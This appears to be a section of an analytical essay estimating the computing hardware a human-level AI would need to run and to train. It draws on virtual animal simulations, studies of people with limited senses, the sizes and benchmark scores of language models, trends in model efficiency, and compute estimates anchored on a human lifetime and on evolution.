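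Artificial networks usually control the virtual bodies of larger animals. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a detailed virtual fruit fly that runs in MuJoCo, a physics engine that calculates how objects move and collide. They used reinforcement learning, which trains by trial, error and reward, to teach networks to imitate the movements of real flies. The virtual fly learned to walk and fly along realistic paths without any of a real fly's neural wiring.

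In 2024, Diego Aldarondo and colleagues did something similar with a virtual rat, training a network to reproduce the movements of real rats. The network's internal activity predicted activity in two movement areas of the rats' brains better than measurements of the rats' movements did. An earlier virtual rodent, trained by Josh Merel and colleagues, saw through a small simulated camera and learned to jump over gaps, search a maze, climb out of a bowl and tap a ball. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) discusses going further by training models on recordings of both brain activity and behaviour and then placing them in virtual bodies.

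In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems claimed to have copied a fly rather than imitated one. "We've uploaded a fruit fly", wrote its chief executive, Michael Andregg, in a post reproduced in Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026). The brain model has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. Futurism describes a company video in which the fly stretches its legs, rubs its front feet together and drinks from a bowl.

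The system combined a brain model from a 2024 paper in *Nature* with a published body simulation called NeuroMechFly v2. NTV's *Bilim insanları bir sinek beynini gerçekten bilgisayara yükledi mi?* (2026) explains that the physics engine tracks facts such as whether a foot is touching the ground. The program converts these into nerve signals, which spread through the brain model, and the model's output moves the body. The company's co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross stressed that nobody had taught the fly to walk.

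*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that several neuroscientists objected, asking how the brain model could control the body when it seemed to lack anything like a spinal cord. According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Andregg acknowledged that Eon couldn't trace the actual motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. Something other than the copied wiring must therefore have turned the brain's commands into coordinated steps. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and had advised Eon, said he had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

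Eon also claimed that the fly's behaviour was 91% accurate, but at the time it offered only social media posts and a blog post as evidence. Shahab Bakhtiari, a neuroscientist at the University of Montreal, said the blog post was insufficient to support the claims. Carboncopies calls for careful definitions and agreed measures of success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*.

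*The digital sphinx*, a paper in *eLife*, answered Eon with a deliberately absurd model in which a worm's brain controls a fly's body. The researchers trained the combination by reinforcement learning, and a reviewer found its imitation of natural behaviour satisfying. Realistic movement in a virtual animal is therefore poor evidence that its brain is a faithful copy.

Similar demonstrations multiplied in September 2026, after the release of a wiring map of a male fly's central nervous system. The map covers more than 166,000 neurons, and programmers soon used it to play Doom and Super Mario 64, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose source code he could find and concluded that most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The one that played Beat Saber,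 a rhythm game, had been trained too heavily on one song and made little use of its visual input.

A single graphics chip can simulate an insect-sized nervous system, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, so hardware is no longer the obstacle at this scale. The virtual animals are good evidence that basic control of a body takes little computing compared with estimates for a human brain. But they do little more than move around, feed and groom themselves, so they provide almost no evidence about general intelligence.

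### People with few senses or no limbs

Deafblind people offer better evidence of how little sensory input a general intelligence can develop with. An illness left Helen Keller deaf and blind at 19 months. Shortly before she turned seven, her teacher, Anne Sullivan, began to spell words into her hand. Keller graduated from Radcliffe College in 1904 and became a well-known author. Half a century before Keller, Laura Bridgman had learned language by touch after losing her sight and hearing at two, along with most of her smell and taste.

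A count of nerve fibres gives a rough idea of how much input they had lost. The two optic nerves together have about 2 million fibres, and the two hearing nerves about 60,000. In 2020 Giulia Corniani and Hannes Saal estimated that about 230,000 fibres carry touch from the whole skin. Across these three senses, a deaf and blind person has about a tenth of the usual input fibres.

But Keller had seen and heard for 19 months, and she had begun to talk before her illness. People born deaf and blind would be a stricter test, but poor results are hard to interpret because the infections and genetic conditions that damage both the eyes and ears often affect the brain too. Touch is also a rich sense. It let Keller explore objects from every side and feel them respond, which a system with one fixed eye can't do.

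Blindness from birth is more common, and it doesn't prevent normal intelligence. In *The AGINAO Self-Programming Engine*, Skaba (2018) wondered whether his robot's 1,280 by 960 pixel camera would be enough for human-level intelligence. He also asked whether a machine would need vision at all, given how well people born blind can reason, but left that question open. He still believed that an advanced system had to act in a natural environment.

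Blind people use their visual cortex for other tasks, so their abilities don't show that a brain can do without it. In 2004 Amir Amedi and colleagues used magnetic pulses to disrupt this region while volunteers thought of verbs to go with nouns. The pulses caused mistakes in blind people but not in sighted ones. A machine without eyes may therefore need fewer inputs, but perhaps not much less processing.

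Limbs seem even less essential. Hirotada Ototake, a Japanese writer born with almost no arms or legs, graduated from Waseda University and worked as a sports journalist and a teacher. In 2016 Gilles Vannuscorps and Alfonso Caramazza tested five people born without normal arms and found that they recognised and understood hand movements as well as other people did. This counts against the theory that we understand an action by rehearsing it with our own muscles. But all these people could move their eyes, head and mouth, and nobody has seen a human mind develop with no way to act at all.

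### A billion bits in and ten bits out

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that the human senses collect about 10^9 bits per second, while human behaviour proceeds at only about 10 bits per second.

The higher figure comes mainly from the eye. Each cone, a cell used for daylight vision, can transmit about 270 bits per second, and each eye has about 6 million cones, for a total of about 1.6 × 10^9 bits per second per eye. This is raw capacity, and much of the signal is repetitive because neighbouring cones usually receive nearly the same light.

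Zheng and Meister estimate the information rate of behaviour by counting how many possible actions a person chooses between. A fast typist writes 120 words per minute, or about 10 characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. A champion who solves a Rubik's cube blindfolded must first memorise which of about 4 × 10^19 arrangements the cube is in, which is 65 bits. The champion does this in about 5.5 seconds, a rate of about 12 bits per second. Other tasks, including video games and memory contests, give similar rates.

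Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied that such tasks leave out the unconscious control of the body. Someone who trips on a kerb must adjust many muscles within a fraction of a second, and people make smaller corrections all the time as they stand and walk. Counting these adjustments would raise the rate a great deal. Estimates for language also depend on the method. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and colleagues estimated that speech in 17 languages conveys about 39 bits per second, but the figure would have been lower if they had used more context to predict each syllable.

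These objections weaken the claim about the whole nervous system more than the claim about deliberate thought. A virtual body doesn't have to balance on two legs, and much of what we associate with human intelligence, such as writing a proof or planning a business, can be done with a keyboard. At 10 or even 40 bits per second, the system's output could be very simple.

We can infer from the 10 bits per second how low-bandwidth the connection to a body could be, but almost nothing about the size of the brain, because an output that carries little information can take a lot of computation to choose. A chess player who picks one of 32 legal moves produces 5 bits, whether the choice took a glance or an hour. Deep Blue's moves carried no more information than that, yet choosing them took trillions of instructions per second.

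### What a plain body would save

Estimates suggest that 18% to nearly 30% of the human cortex deals mainly with vision, and roughly another 7% controls movement. The table applies these shares to a system that runs at Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, with nine-tenths of that compute in the cortex, and compares the compute saved with the compute needed for some replacements.

| Change | FLOP/s |
|---|---|
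| Leave out the visual cortex | Saves 1.6 to 2.7 × 10^14 |
| Leave out the movement areas of the cortex | Saves about 6 × 10^13 |
| Add a program that labels ten pictures a second | Costs about 10^10 |
| Add the physics of a simple human-shaped body | Costs about 3 × 10^8 |
| Add detailed scenery that keeps one RTX 4090 fully busy | Costs up to 8 × 10^13 |

In a test that MuJoCo's developers published in 2012, a 12-core computer could calculate the motion of a simple humanoid body about 400,000 times per second. Updating the body every millisecond takes only 1,000 of these calculations per second, or about 1/400 of the capacity of that computer, whose top speed was roughly 10^11 FLOP/s.

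Leaving out all vision and movement areas would make a system at most about a third smaller, and leaving out hearing and touch as well might bring the reduction to half. This is small compared with the differences between published estimates, which span orders of magnitude. The real reduction would probably be smaller still, since the visual cortex of some blind people helps with language.

Simulating a simple body takes almost no computing, but simulating a realistic world can take a lot. If a whole mind ran at 10^14 FLOP/s, as Byrnes thinks possible, leaving out vision and movement would save about 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, and rendering detailed scenery could take more than twice that. A simple body therefore saves computing only if its virtual world is also fairly simple, or if the system deals with the real world through cameras and text.

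An artificial system may learn less in a simple virtual world. Kugele and colleagues point out that most simulators concentrate on sight, whereas human skin alone has four kinds of receptor for pressure and stretching. They cite a survey of 82 roboticists, many of whom saw a large gap between simulation and reality. But Kugele's group is asking whether we can learn about real humans from virtual ones, which is a stricter test than matching human abilities. They compare a virtual human to a digital copy of an old pocket watch, which tells the time correctly but has no springs, so it is useless for studying how the original works.

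Skills learned in a simulation can also carry over to reality, but learning them may take a lot of practice. In 2019 OpenAI trained a network entirely in simulation to turn a Rubik's cube with a robot hand, constantly varying details such as the cube's size and the friction. The training took the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice. The real hand then completed the hardest scrambles about a fifth of the time.

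The most serious problem with a simple virtual world might be a lack of other people. In a study published in 2007, Charles Nelson and colleagues randomly assigned young children in Romanian orphanages to stay or move to foster families. At four and a half, those who had stayed had an average IQ of 73, compared with 81 for those in foster care and 109 for children who had always lived with their own families. The orphanage children had working senses and real objects around them, but very little attention from adults. Keller had far less sensory input, but her teacher spent most of the day with her.

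Each simulated human-level companion would take as much computing as the system itself. Real people could join through a keyboard, which would take almost no computing, but the system could then learn from them only as fast as they talk.

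## What the size of present AI systems shows

Some developers publish the exact sizes of their language models. These models provide more direct evidence about hardware than the brain does, because the number of operations per connection is known, whereas for the brain it has to be guessed. The evidence is partial, since no existing system can learn and do everything a person can.

### What a large open model needs

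In October 2026 the French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4 for anyone to download. The model has 1.05 trillion parameters and uses 52 billion of them for any one token, according to Mistral (2026). news.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that it is a mixture-of-experts model, and that each step uses only four of its 128 specialised sub-networks, plus a shared one.

At two operations per active parameter, producing one token takes about 10^11 FLOP. Producing 50 tokens per second, which is faster than most people read, takes about 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s. This estimate excludes the computation needed to process earlier text, which grows as the text gets longer. It is about a 200th of the 10^15 FLOP/s that Carlsmith thinks would probably be enough to match a brain, and half the low end of his range.

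Memory is a much bigger obstacle. At one byte per parameter, the model fills 1.05 terabytes, the combined memory of 44 RTX 4090s. To produce 50 tokens per second for a single user, a machine must read 52 gigabytes of active parameters from memory 50 times a second. That takes 2.6 times the memory bandwidth of one 4090, while the arithmetic takes only 6% of its computing speed. All the examples in the model's documentation use eight graphics chips. But renting the model costs only about 38 cents for an hour of continuous writing at 50 tokens per second, since Mistral charges $2.10 per million tokens of output.

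If Mistral Large 4 had human-level general intelligence, 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s would be enough for such intelligence. But Mistral's own documentation puts several Chinese open models ahead of it. The strongest systems are closed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish their sizes. Outsiders have tried to infer them from the models' speed and price. In December 2024 Ege Erdil of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had around 200 billion parameters, about a tenth of the reported size of GPT-4.

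However, a model's price is a poor guide to its size. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 27B has only 27 billion parameters, yet its output costs $3.00 per million tokens, according to *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page by Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models. Mistral charges less for a model 39 times as large.

Even the strongest closed models differ from people in how they learn. A new employee gets better at the job over months, but a model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so anything it picks up while working lasts only as long as the text in its context or the notes it keeps. Common tests hardly measure this kind of learning on the job. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* includes tasks from business projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of files, but a model does each task in a separate run, without its own earlier work. For later tasks, it may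 instead get standard files that are the same for every model. A high score would therefore show that a system can do many parts of a job, but not that it could learn the job.

### The best model that fits on one card

Qwen3.8 27B, released in August 2026, is the strongest candidate for the best model that runs on a single gaming card. At 4 bits per parameter it needs 13.5 gigabytes, which leaves room for working data in the RTX 4090's 24 gigabytes of memory. Artificial Analysis measured its speed at 64 tokens per second, which requires about 3.5 × 10^12 FLOP/s.

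Qwen 3.8 27B scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a weighted average of tests in fields such as coding and science. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that this matched the score of one of OpenAI's closed models and came within a point of two far larger open ones. The table also includes the score of Qwen's previous model of the same size, taken from Qubrid's *Qwen3.8 27B benchmarks*.

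| Model | Total parameters | Score, version 4.1.1 of the index |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 27B | 27 billion | 38 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 27 billion | 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Undisclosed | 52 |
| GLM-5.2 | 753 billion | 53 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 trillion | 53 |

None of the three rivals was the strongest closed system of the time, so people with the card did not have the world's best AI at home. The comparison with DeepSeek also overstates the saving in computation. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 63 times as many parameters, but it is another mixture-of-experts model, so the gap in operations is much smaller than the gap in memory.

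Artificial Analysis has since replaced most of the tests with harder ones. On version 5.0.2, Qwen3.8 27B scores 20, while the median for comparable models is 11. The new index has no human score, so 20 does not mean a fifth of a person's ability. But a model that scores 20 out of 100 on professional and scientific tasks clearly has much room for improvement.

The model can also be compressed further. In November 2026 the company PrismML published a version that takes up 5.9 gigabytes, or about 1.75 bits per parameter. HeadTopics' *Qwen3.8 27Bを5.9GBまで省メモリ化しつつエージェント性能を維持したAIモデル「Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B」が公開される* (2026) reports that this version still does worse than the original on tests of working independently, though the gap is smaller than it was for PrismML's previous version. In one demonstration it traced a bug, wrote a fix and tested it, making 180 calls to software tools without an internet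 connection.

### How fast a given ability shrinks

Qwen's gain of 14 points at a constant size suggests that today's models are much larger than the smallest that could do the same work. Chaojun Xiao and colleagues at Tsinghua University tried to measure how quickly the necessary size falls. They used a family of reference models to calculate how many parameters a model of that design would need to match a given model's test scores. They then divided this number by the given model's actual number of parameters to get its "capability density". For example, a model with 3 billion parameters that does as well as a reference model with 6 billion has a density of 2.

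In the version of their study published in 2025, the highest density doubled about every 3.5 months, a pattern they named the densing law. The size needed for a fixed score therefore falls about elevenfold each year. For example, MiniCPM, with 2.4 billion parameters, matched Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model about four months after the Mistral model was released. Some of the researchers worked with the company that makes MiniCPM, but other evidence fits their rate. According to Stanford's AI Index, the smallest model to score above 60% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, had 540 billion parameters in 2022 and 3.8 billion in 2024. That is a 142-fold reduction, equivalent to halving every 3.4 months.

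Epoch AI found in August 2025 that the best performance of any AI model becomes available on a gaming graphics card after six to twelve months. HyperAI's *Open-Source Small LLMs Reach GPT‑5‑Level Intelligence* describes an Artificial Analysis report of April 2026 in which Qwen3.5 27B equalled GPT-5 at its medium setting, eight months after OpenAI released GPT-5. Epoch AI warned that developers of small models may tune them more closely to the tests, so the lag in everyday use could be longer.

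Estimates of how fast algorithms improve are much lower than the rate given by the densing law. Anson Ho and colleagues found in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a fixed standard had halved about every eight months since 2012. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the price of running models at a fixed level of performance was falling five- to tenfold a year, but only about threefold once they removed the effects of cheaper hardware and competition between companies. The table lists these estimates beside the OpenAI analysis that Ngo cited.

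| Estimate | What becomes cheaper | Improvement per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training an image classifier | 1.7-fold | 5-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Training a language model | 3-fold | 20- to 30-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a language model | 3-fold | 27-fold |
| Xiao and colleagues | Number of parameters | 11-fold | About 1,300-fold |

The estimates conflict less than they seem to, because a developer can get the same ability from a smaller model by training it on more text. By a common rule, training a model to a given standard takes the least compute at about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 100 times that ratio. The result was a far better small model, but some of the improvement came from the extra training rather than from better methods. A second study by Gundlach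 and colleagues gives another reason for caution, since it found that most of the gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 came from changes that help large models much more than small ones.

Byrnes allows three years for a new kind of AI to shrink until it fits on one card. In that time, it could shrink from more than a thousand cards to one at the rate the densing law implies, or from about 27 cards to one if it improved threefold each year. Neither rate comes from a brain-like system, and a new design might shrink faster at first because nobody has yet removed its obvious waste.

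Models can't keep shrinking at this rate indefinitely either. If they did, a model with 7 million parameters would match Mistral Large 4 in about five years. At 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, it could store 1.75 megabytes, roughly what Mollica and Piantadosi estimate an English speaker has to learn about the language alone. That would leave no room for law, chemistry or anything else. Below some size, then, a model must lose knowledge, even if it keeps other abilities.

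Scientific American's account of the AI Index reported that the computing used per model was doubling every five months, while companies also released very capable small models. Developers may simply want to go beyond what small models can do, but the growth in computing suggests that they still expect size to help.

### Thinking for longer instead of being larger

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, which lets it use more operations on a hard problem without having more parameters. Artificial Analysis tested Qwen3.8 27B at several settings, so the parameters are the same in every row of this table.

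| Reasoning setting | Score, version 5.0.2 | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 13.3 |
| Low | 16 | 19.7 |
| Medium | 18 | 23.3 |
| Highest | 20 | 28.8 |

Reasoning doubles the score and takes a little over twice as long. The first six extra minutes add 6 points, but the last five and a half add only 2.

This trade suits a gaming card, which has plenty of computing speed but too little memory. The total amount of computing is also modest. In 28.8 minutes the model can write about 110,000 tokens, which takes 6 × 10^15 FLOP, or six seconds of the brain's computing by Carlsmith's estimate. But the model reads far more than it writes, partly because it has to go back to the same material at each step. If it had to process all that text afresh every time, the total would equal about eight minutes of the brain's computing.

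In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues compared a small model given extra computation on each mathematics problem with a larger model, keeping total computing equal. On problems the small model could sometimes solve without the extra computation, adding it could make the small model better than one 14 times as large. On the hardest problems, the larger model did better. If a model has almost no chance of finding the right approach, trying many times mostly produces more wrong answers.

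Longer reasoning can't supply facts that the model never stored, and it slows the model down. Qwen3.8 27B takes almost twice as long per task as comparable models. Human-level intelligence has to work at about human speed, so longer reasoning can make up for only a limited reduction in size.

### Puzzle solvers with a few million parameters

Some much smaller networks seem to reason well. In June 2025 Guan Wang and colleagues at the company Sapient Intelligence published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters. They tested it on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles using grids of coloured squares. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few grids before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

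The network has two parts that pass information back and forth. One updates at every step, and the other only after the first has taken several steps. The program then feeds the result back in to improve it, up to 16 times. Training used only about 1,000 puzzles and no general text. For ARC-AGI, each puzzle was turned into many by rotating the grids and swapping the colours. The network solved 40% of the public test puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test. On puzzles that the organisers keep hidden, it solved 32% in ARC-AGI-1 and only 2% in the harder ARC-AGI-2.

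ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, then tested which parts of the system produced its score. Replacing the two-part design with an ordinary transformer of the same size lowered the score by only about 5 percentage points. The repeated improvement mattered much more, since adding one round raised the score by 13 points.

The network's training set included the worked examples, though not the answers, from the puzzles researchers used to test it. When ARC Prize trained the network on those examples alone, it solved 31% of the puzzles, compared with 41% when it also trained on other puzzles. Most of its ability therefore came from practising the rules in the test puzzles, and little carried over from one puzzle to another. The network also identifies each puzzle by a learned label, so it can't attempt a new one without more training.

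In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal published a much simpler model, the Tiny Recursive Model. It has a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters, which it uses repeatedly to update a draft answer and a set of working notes. It solved 45% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 8% of those in ARC-AGI-2. In ARC Prize's own tests it scored 40% and 6%. Several language models with far more parameters did worse at the time, although by the end of 2025 the best language models had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-1.

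The two networks show that some problems depend far more on repeated computation than on stored parameters. Repetition can also help language models, and some that run the same layers several times match ordinary models more than twice their size on standard tests. But neither network shows that general intelligence fits into a few million parameters. They produce only grids, and they can't read a question or explain an answer. A person can work out the rule of a new puzzle from two or three examples and can also do many unrelated tasks, while the Tiny Recursive Model needs about three days of training on four H100 chips before it can do its one kind of task.

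*I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, a post on an AI safety forum, made the much stronger prediction that research like the Hierarchical Reasoning Model would produce, within six months, a small model about as good as GPT-4 that would keep learning as it ran. The fairly small Qwen models can outperform GPT-4, but they are language models with a thousand times as many parameters as the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and they reached that performance by training on enormous amounts of text.

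### A small core that looks things up

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks much of a language model's size is wasted on memorised facts. In 2025 he proposed a "cognitive core", a model of a few billion parameters that stores as little encyclopedic knowledge as possible but keeps the ability to think. It would look up facts when needed, and would have to detect when it lacked information. In an interview later that year he suggested that in 20 years a very good core might need only about a billion parameters.

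He argues that most text on the internet is junk, so a network trained on it needs many parameters just to absorb it. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments give this some support, since junk in the training text drastically reduced how much useful knowledge their networks stored. A billion-parameter core would take up a gigabyte at 8 bits per parameter and need about 10^11 FLOP/s to produce 50 tokens per second. A gaming card could easily run it, but Yudkowsky's home computer from 1995 wouldn't have enough working memory and would need about 20 seconds for each token.

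The proposal depends on whether a system can still think when knowledge is removed, and there is some evidence that it can. In 2023 Tian Jin and colleagues made language models smaller, partly by deleting their least important connections. Cutting a model by more than 30% seriously damaged its recall of facts from training, but its ability to use information given in the question largely survived cuts of 60% to 70%.

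Comparisons between finished models show a similar pattern. The AI company Thinking Machines released two versions of a model called Inkling. The smaller has 276 billion parameters, less than a third as many as the larger, but scores 40 on the Intelligence Index compared with the larger one's 41, according to The Decoder's *Thinking Machines bets on efficiency over size with its second model*. The smaller version does slightly better on several coding and reasoning tests, including hard science questions (89% to 87%), but worse on factual knowledge.

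It also falls behind on agent tasks, in which a model has to carry out a long series of actions unaided. This weakens the case for Karpathy's cognitive core, because such tasks resemble real jobs more closely than exam questions do. A model that doesn't detect a gap in its knowledge, such as what a client probably meant, won't search for the missing information. Knowledge and thinking may be harder to separate than the idea requires.

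In *The UnReasonable Effectiveness of small LLMs*, the blogger dnhkng tries to use the brain to estimate the size of the core. He compares three AI systems with brain regions that do similar work. For example, a speech recogniser with 600 million parameters corresponds to about 100 million neurons in the auditory cortex, or about six parameters per neuron. The ratios for speech production and vision are 0.8 and 1.6. Applying this range to the 1.3 billion neurons he gives for the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning and reasoning, gives an estimate of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

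He calls this highly speculative, and it is hard to rely on. A speech recogniser also does work that the brain's language areas do, and reasoning uses more of the brain than the prefrontal cortex. The cortex has more than 5,000 synapses per neuron, so the ratios would mean that one parameter is equivalent to roughly a thousand synapses or more. He also takes the success of models with 12 to 14 billion parameters as confirmation, although these are larger than his calculation predicts.

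His practical suggestion, which is more useful, is to connect a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model to small networks for sight, hearing and speech, and to keep its reference material on a disk. The three sensory networks would add less than a billion parameters in total. Such a system could run on one card today, but its general intelligence would be limited to that of the reasoning model.

### Whether small models are as good as their scores

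All this evidence relies on tests, which can make small models look better than they are. Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion parameters, scores 84.8% on MMLU, while dnhkng gives about 89.8% for human experts. This doesn't show that Phi-4 can do nearly everything the experts can, because the exam only requires choosing among four answers to questions that resemble a lot of published text.

Models can also score well on a test by memorising its questions. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues at the company Scale AI wrote new arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K, a popular school-level test. Some families of models, including Microsoft's Phi, did up to 8% worse on the new problems, a sign that they had partly memorised the old ones. The strongest closed models did about equally well on both. Artificial Analysis guards against memorisation by keeping some tasks private, including 657 that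 involve office software. Its new index has harder tasks, which lower every model's score, so Qwen's fall from 52 to 20 isn't evidence that it had memorised the old tests.

A related problem affects studies that make models smaller. Researchers at Meta removed up to half the layers of some language models with very little loss on question-answering tests, according to Communications of the ACM. The removed layers may have been useless, or they may have done things that answering such questions doesn't require.

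Another objection is that many small models get their abilities from large ones. In distillation, developers train a small "student" network on the output of a large "teacher". Nvidia's researchers combined this with pruning to make a family of small models with less than 3% of the original training data, according to Communications of the ACM. In 2025, DeepSeek compared distillation with learning by trial and error. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from the company's much larger R1 solved 73% of the problems in a mathematics competition, while a model of the same size trained by trial and error solved 47%.

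Small models trained on a larger model's answers sometimes copy its style without matching its ability. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained small models on answers from ChatGPT, and people who compared the answers thought the copies were about as good. More careful tests showed that the copies had hardly improved at tasks that were rare in their training examples. Similarly, Xiao and colleagues found that most shrunken models had a lower capability density than the originals, which they put down to too little training after the models were cut down.

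A small "student" model can be trained using a larger "teacher" model. If the student only appears to match the teacher, its size is weak evidence of how much hardware the teacher's abilities need. If it can really do the same work, its need for a teacher during training is a much weaker objection, because the teacher doesn't have to be present when the student runs. People also learn most of what they know from others, and we don't count a teacher's brain as part of the pupil's. A small human-level system might be impossible to create without a large one, yet run on a single graphics card once made.

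## How much computing it would take to learn

A system that can run on one gaming graphics card might still need a data centre to train it. The best reason to think training could take little computing is that every person learns with one brain in a few decades.

### A human upbringing in operations

The total computing a person uses to learn is the brain's computing speed multiplied by the length of an upbringing. Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s gives 10^24 FLOP over 10^9 seconds (about 32 years). Byrnes's ceiling of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain gives about 6 × 10^22 FLOP over 20 years.

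The table compares these totals with those for three language models. OpenAI and xAI don't publish their training totals, so the figures for GPT-4 and Grok 4 are estimates by Epoch AI.

| What learned | Training compute in FLOP |
|---|---|
| A person, 20 years at 10^14 FLOP/s | 6 × 10^22 |
| Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter version | 7 × 10^23 |
| A person, 32 years at 10^15 FLOP/s | 10^24 |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10^25 |
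| Grok 4 | 5 × 10^26 |

At Carlsmith's middle estimate of the brain's computing rate, training GPT-4 took as much computing as 20 human upbringings and training Grok 4 took as much as 500. Neither can learn and do everything a person can, so one upbringing's worth of computing isn't enough with the methods that produced them. But if the brain runs at the top of Carlsmith's range, 10^17 FLOP/s, a person uses 10^26 FLOP by age 32, five times GPT-4's total.

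In 2025 a commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimated that 3 × 10^23 FLOP cost roughly $200,000 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 in five years. At the 2025 price, 10^24 FLOP costs about $700,000, and Byrnes's lower total costs about $40,000. Thousands of companies could afford either, but no one yet knows how to make a machine learn as efficiently as a person.

### From one lifetime to all of evolution

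In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used the lifetime calculation in a report on when AI might transform the world economy. She compared several "anchors", estimates of training compute based on biology. The lowest, based on a human lifetime, was 10^24 FLOP before she adjusted it for the inefficiency of machines.

Her highest anchor was the total computing done by all nervous systems since neurons first evolved. She assumed that about 10^21 animals were alive at any time, and that the average one had a brain like a tiny worm's, running at 10^4 FLOP/s. That makes 10^25 FLOP/s in total, or around 10^41 FLOP over roughly a billion years. She gave the lifetime anchor a weight of 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Most of the remaining weight went to estimates in between, based on how much data a network about as powerful as a brain would need.

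Her median date for affordable training was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved her own median for transformative AI to 2040. She had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, but Ho and colleagues later found that for language models it halved every eight months. Yudkowsky raised a more basic objection in 2021, arguing that evolution, brains and AI systems use computing in such different ways that the amount one needs is almost no guide to what another needs.

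Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* disagreed about how much weight to give totals closer to evolution's. One took them seriously because evolution had far more data than any person gets. Another gave them less weight because evolution seems extremely inefficient. The second view fits the record of AI better. Grok 4 used 200 trillion times less computing than Cotra's evolution anchor and still did well on difficult science exams, so a great deal of human ability requires far less than 10^41 FLOP.

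### Raising a mind on one card

Byrnes thinks even the lifetime sum may be too high. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that a human-level system will need something like one gaming graphics card, both to run and to learn from scratch. He also expects training to take a thousandth of the computing that went into training language models in 2022. His example is GPT-4, so the total would be about 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

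An RTX 4090 would need almost eight years for that total. It would need 24 years for a 20-year upbringing at 10^14 FLOP/s, because Byrnes estimates that the card is only about as fast as a brain. He writes in a footnote that training on one card might take "many months", but he expects researchers to use ten H100s or so and finish in a couple of weeks. He assumes that a machine can learn at least 100 times as fast as a person by running faster than neurons do, learning from many experiences at once and avoiding various human inefficiencies.

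Running faster or in parallel shortens the wait without reducing the number of operations. If a mind already uses the whole card at human speed, the card can't run it any faster. Ten H100s can do about 10^16 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, so they could do 2 × 10^22 FLOP in just over three weeks and complete a 20-year upbringing in about ten weeks. In practice the chips wouldn't always run at full speed, so both would take longer, but these estimates are close enough to make his figure for ten H100s reasonable.

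Byrnes's figure for a single card requires less computation than the 20-year total. At the speed used above, that total would take the card 24 years, so finishing within a year would mean cutting the computation to a twenty-fourth. Skipping sleep would cut it by only a third, if a machine could do without sleep. Byrnes hopes better programming will reduce it a hundredfold, which would bring 24 years down to three months, but this is only a guess. Lower precision might also help. A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* noted that the card can reach up to 10^15 operations per second when it multiplies dense grids of numbers. That would cut the 24 years to about two, if the learning algorithm suited such grids.

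Fitting 20 years of learning into two weeks means learning about 500 times as fast as a person does. Many copies of a system can gain experience at the same time and pool what they learn. OpenAI did this with a program that learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, and it accumulated about 45,000 years of play in ten months. This shows that practice can run in parallel very well, but also that the program needed a huge amount of it to learn one game. In 2018 Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that learning from more examples at once speeds up training almost in proportion at first, and then helps less and less. The number of examples worth using at once was larger for harder tasks. Even so, some things have to be learned in order, as a child has to understand numbers before algebra, and running 500 copies at once doesn't change that.

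Some lessons also depend on the outside world. One commenter pointed out that experiments on natural or human systems can't be sped up. Byrnes accepts that a new system won't know things it has had no way to find out, but he expects it to master cryptocurrency, for example, in a day by reading and experimenting with code. This answer is good for subjects that exist mostly on computers, but weaker for chemistry or learning to manage people.

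Another commenter argued that a brain is useless without 5 to 15 years of training, much of it from adults. Byrnes replied that bright, energetic people teach themselves once they have a library or the internet. He thinks a simulated world with blocks to stack, plus free access to the internet and especially YouTube, would probably be enough for a machine with the right learning algorithm. The commenter answered that he knew of brilliant people with little schooling but none who had grown up without other people.

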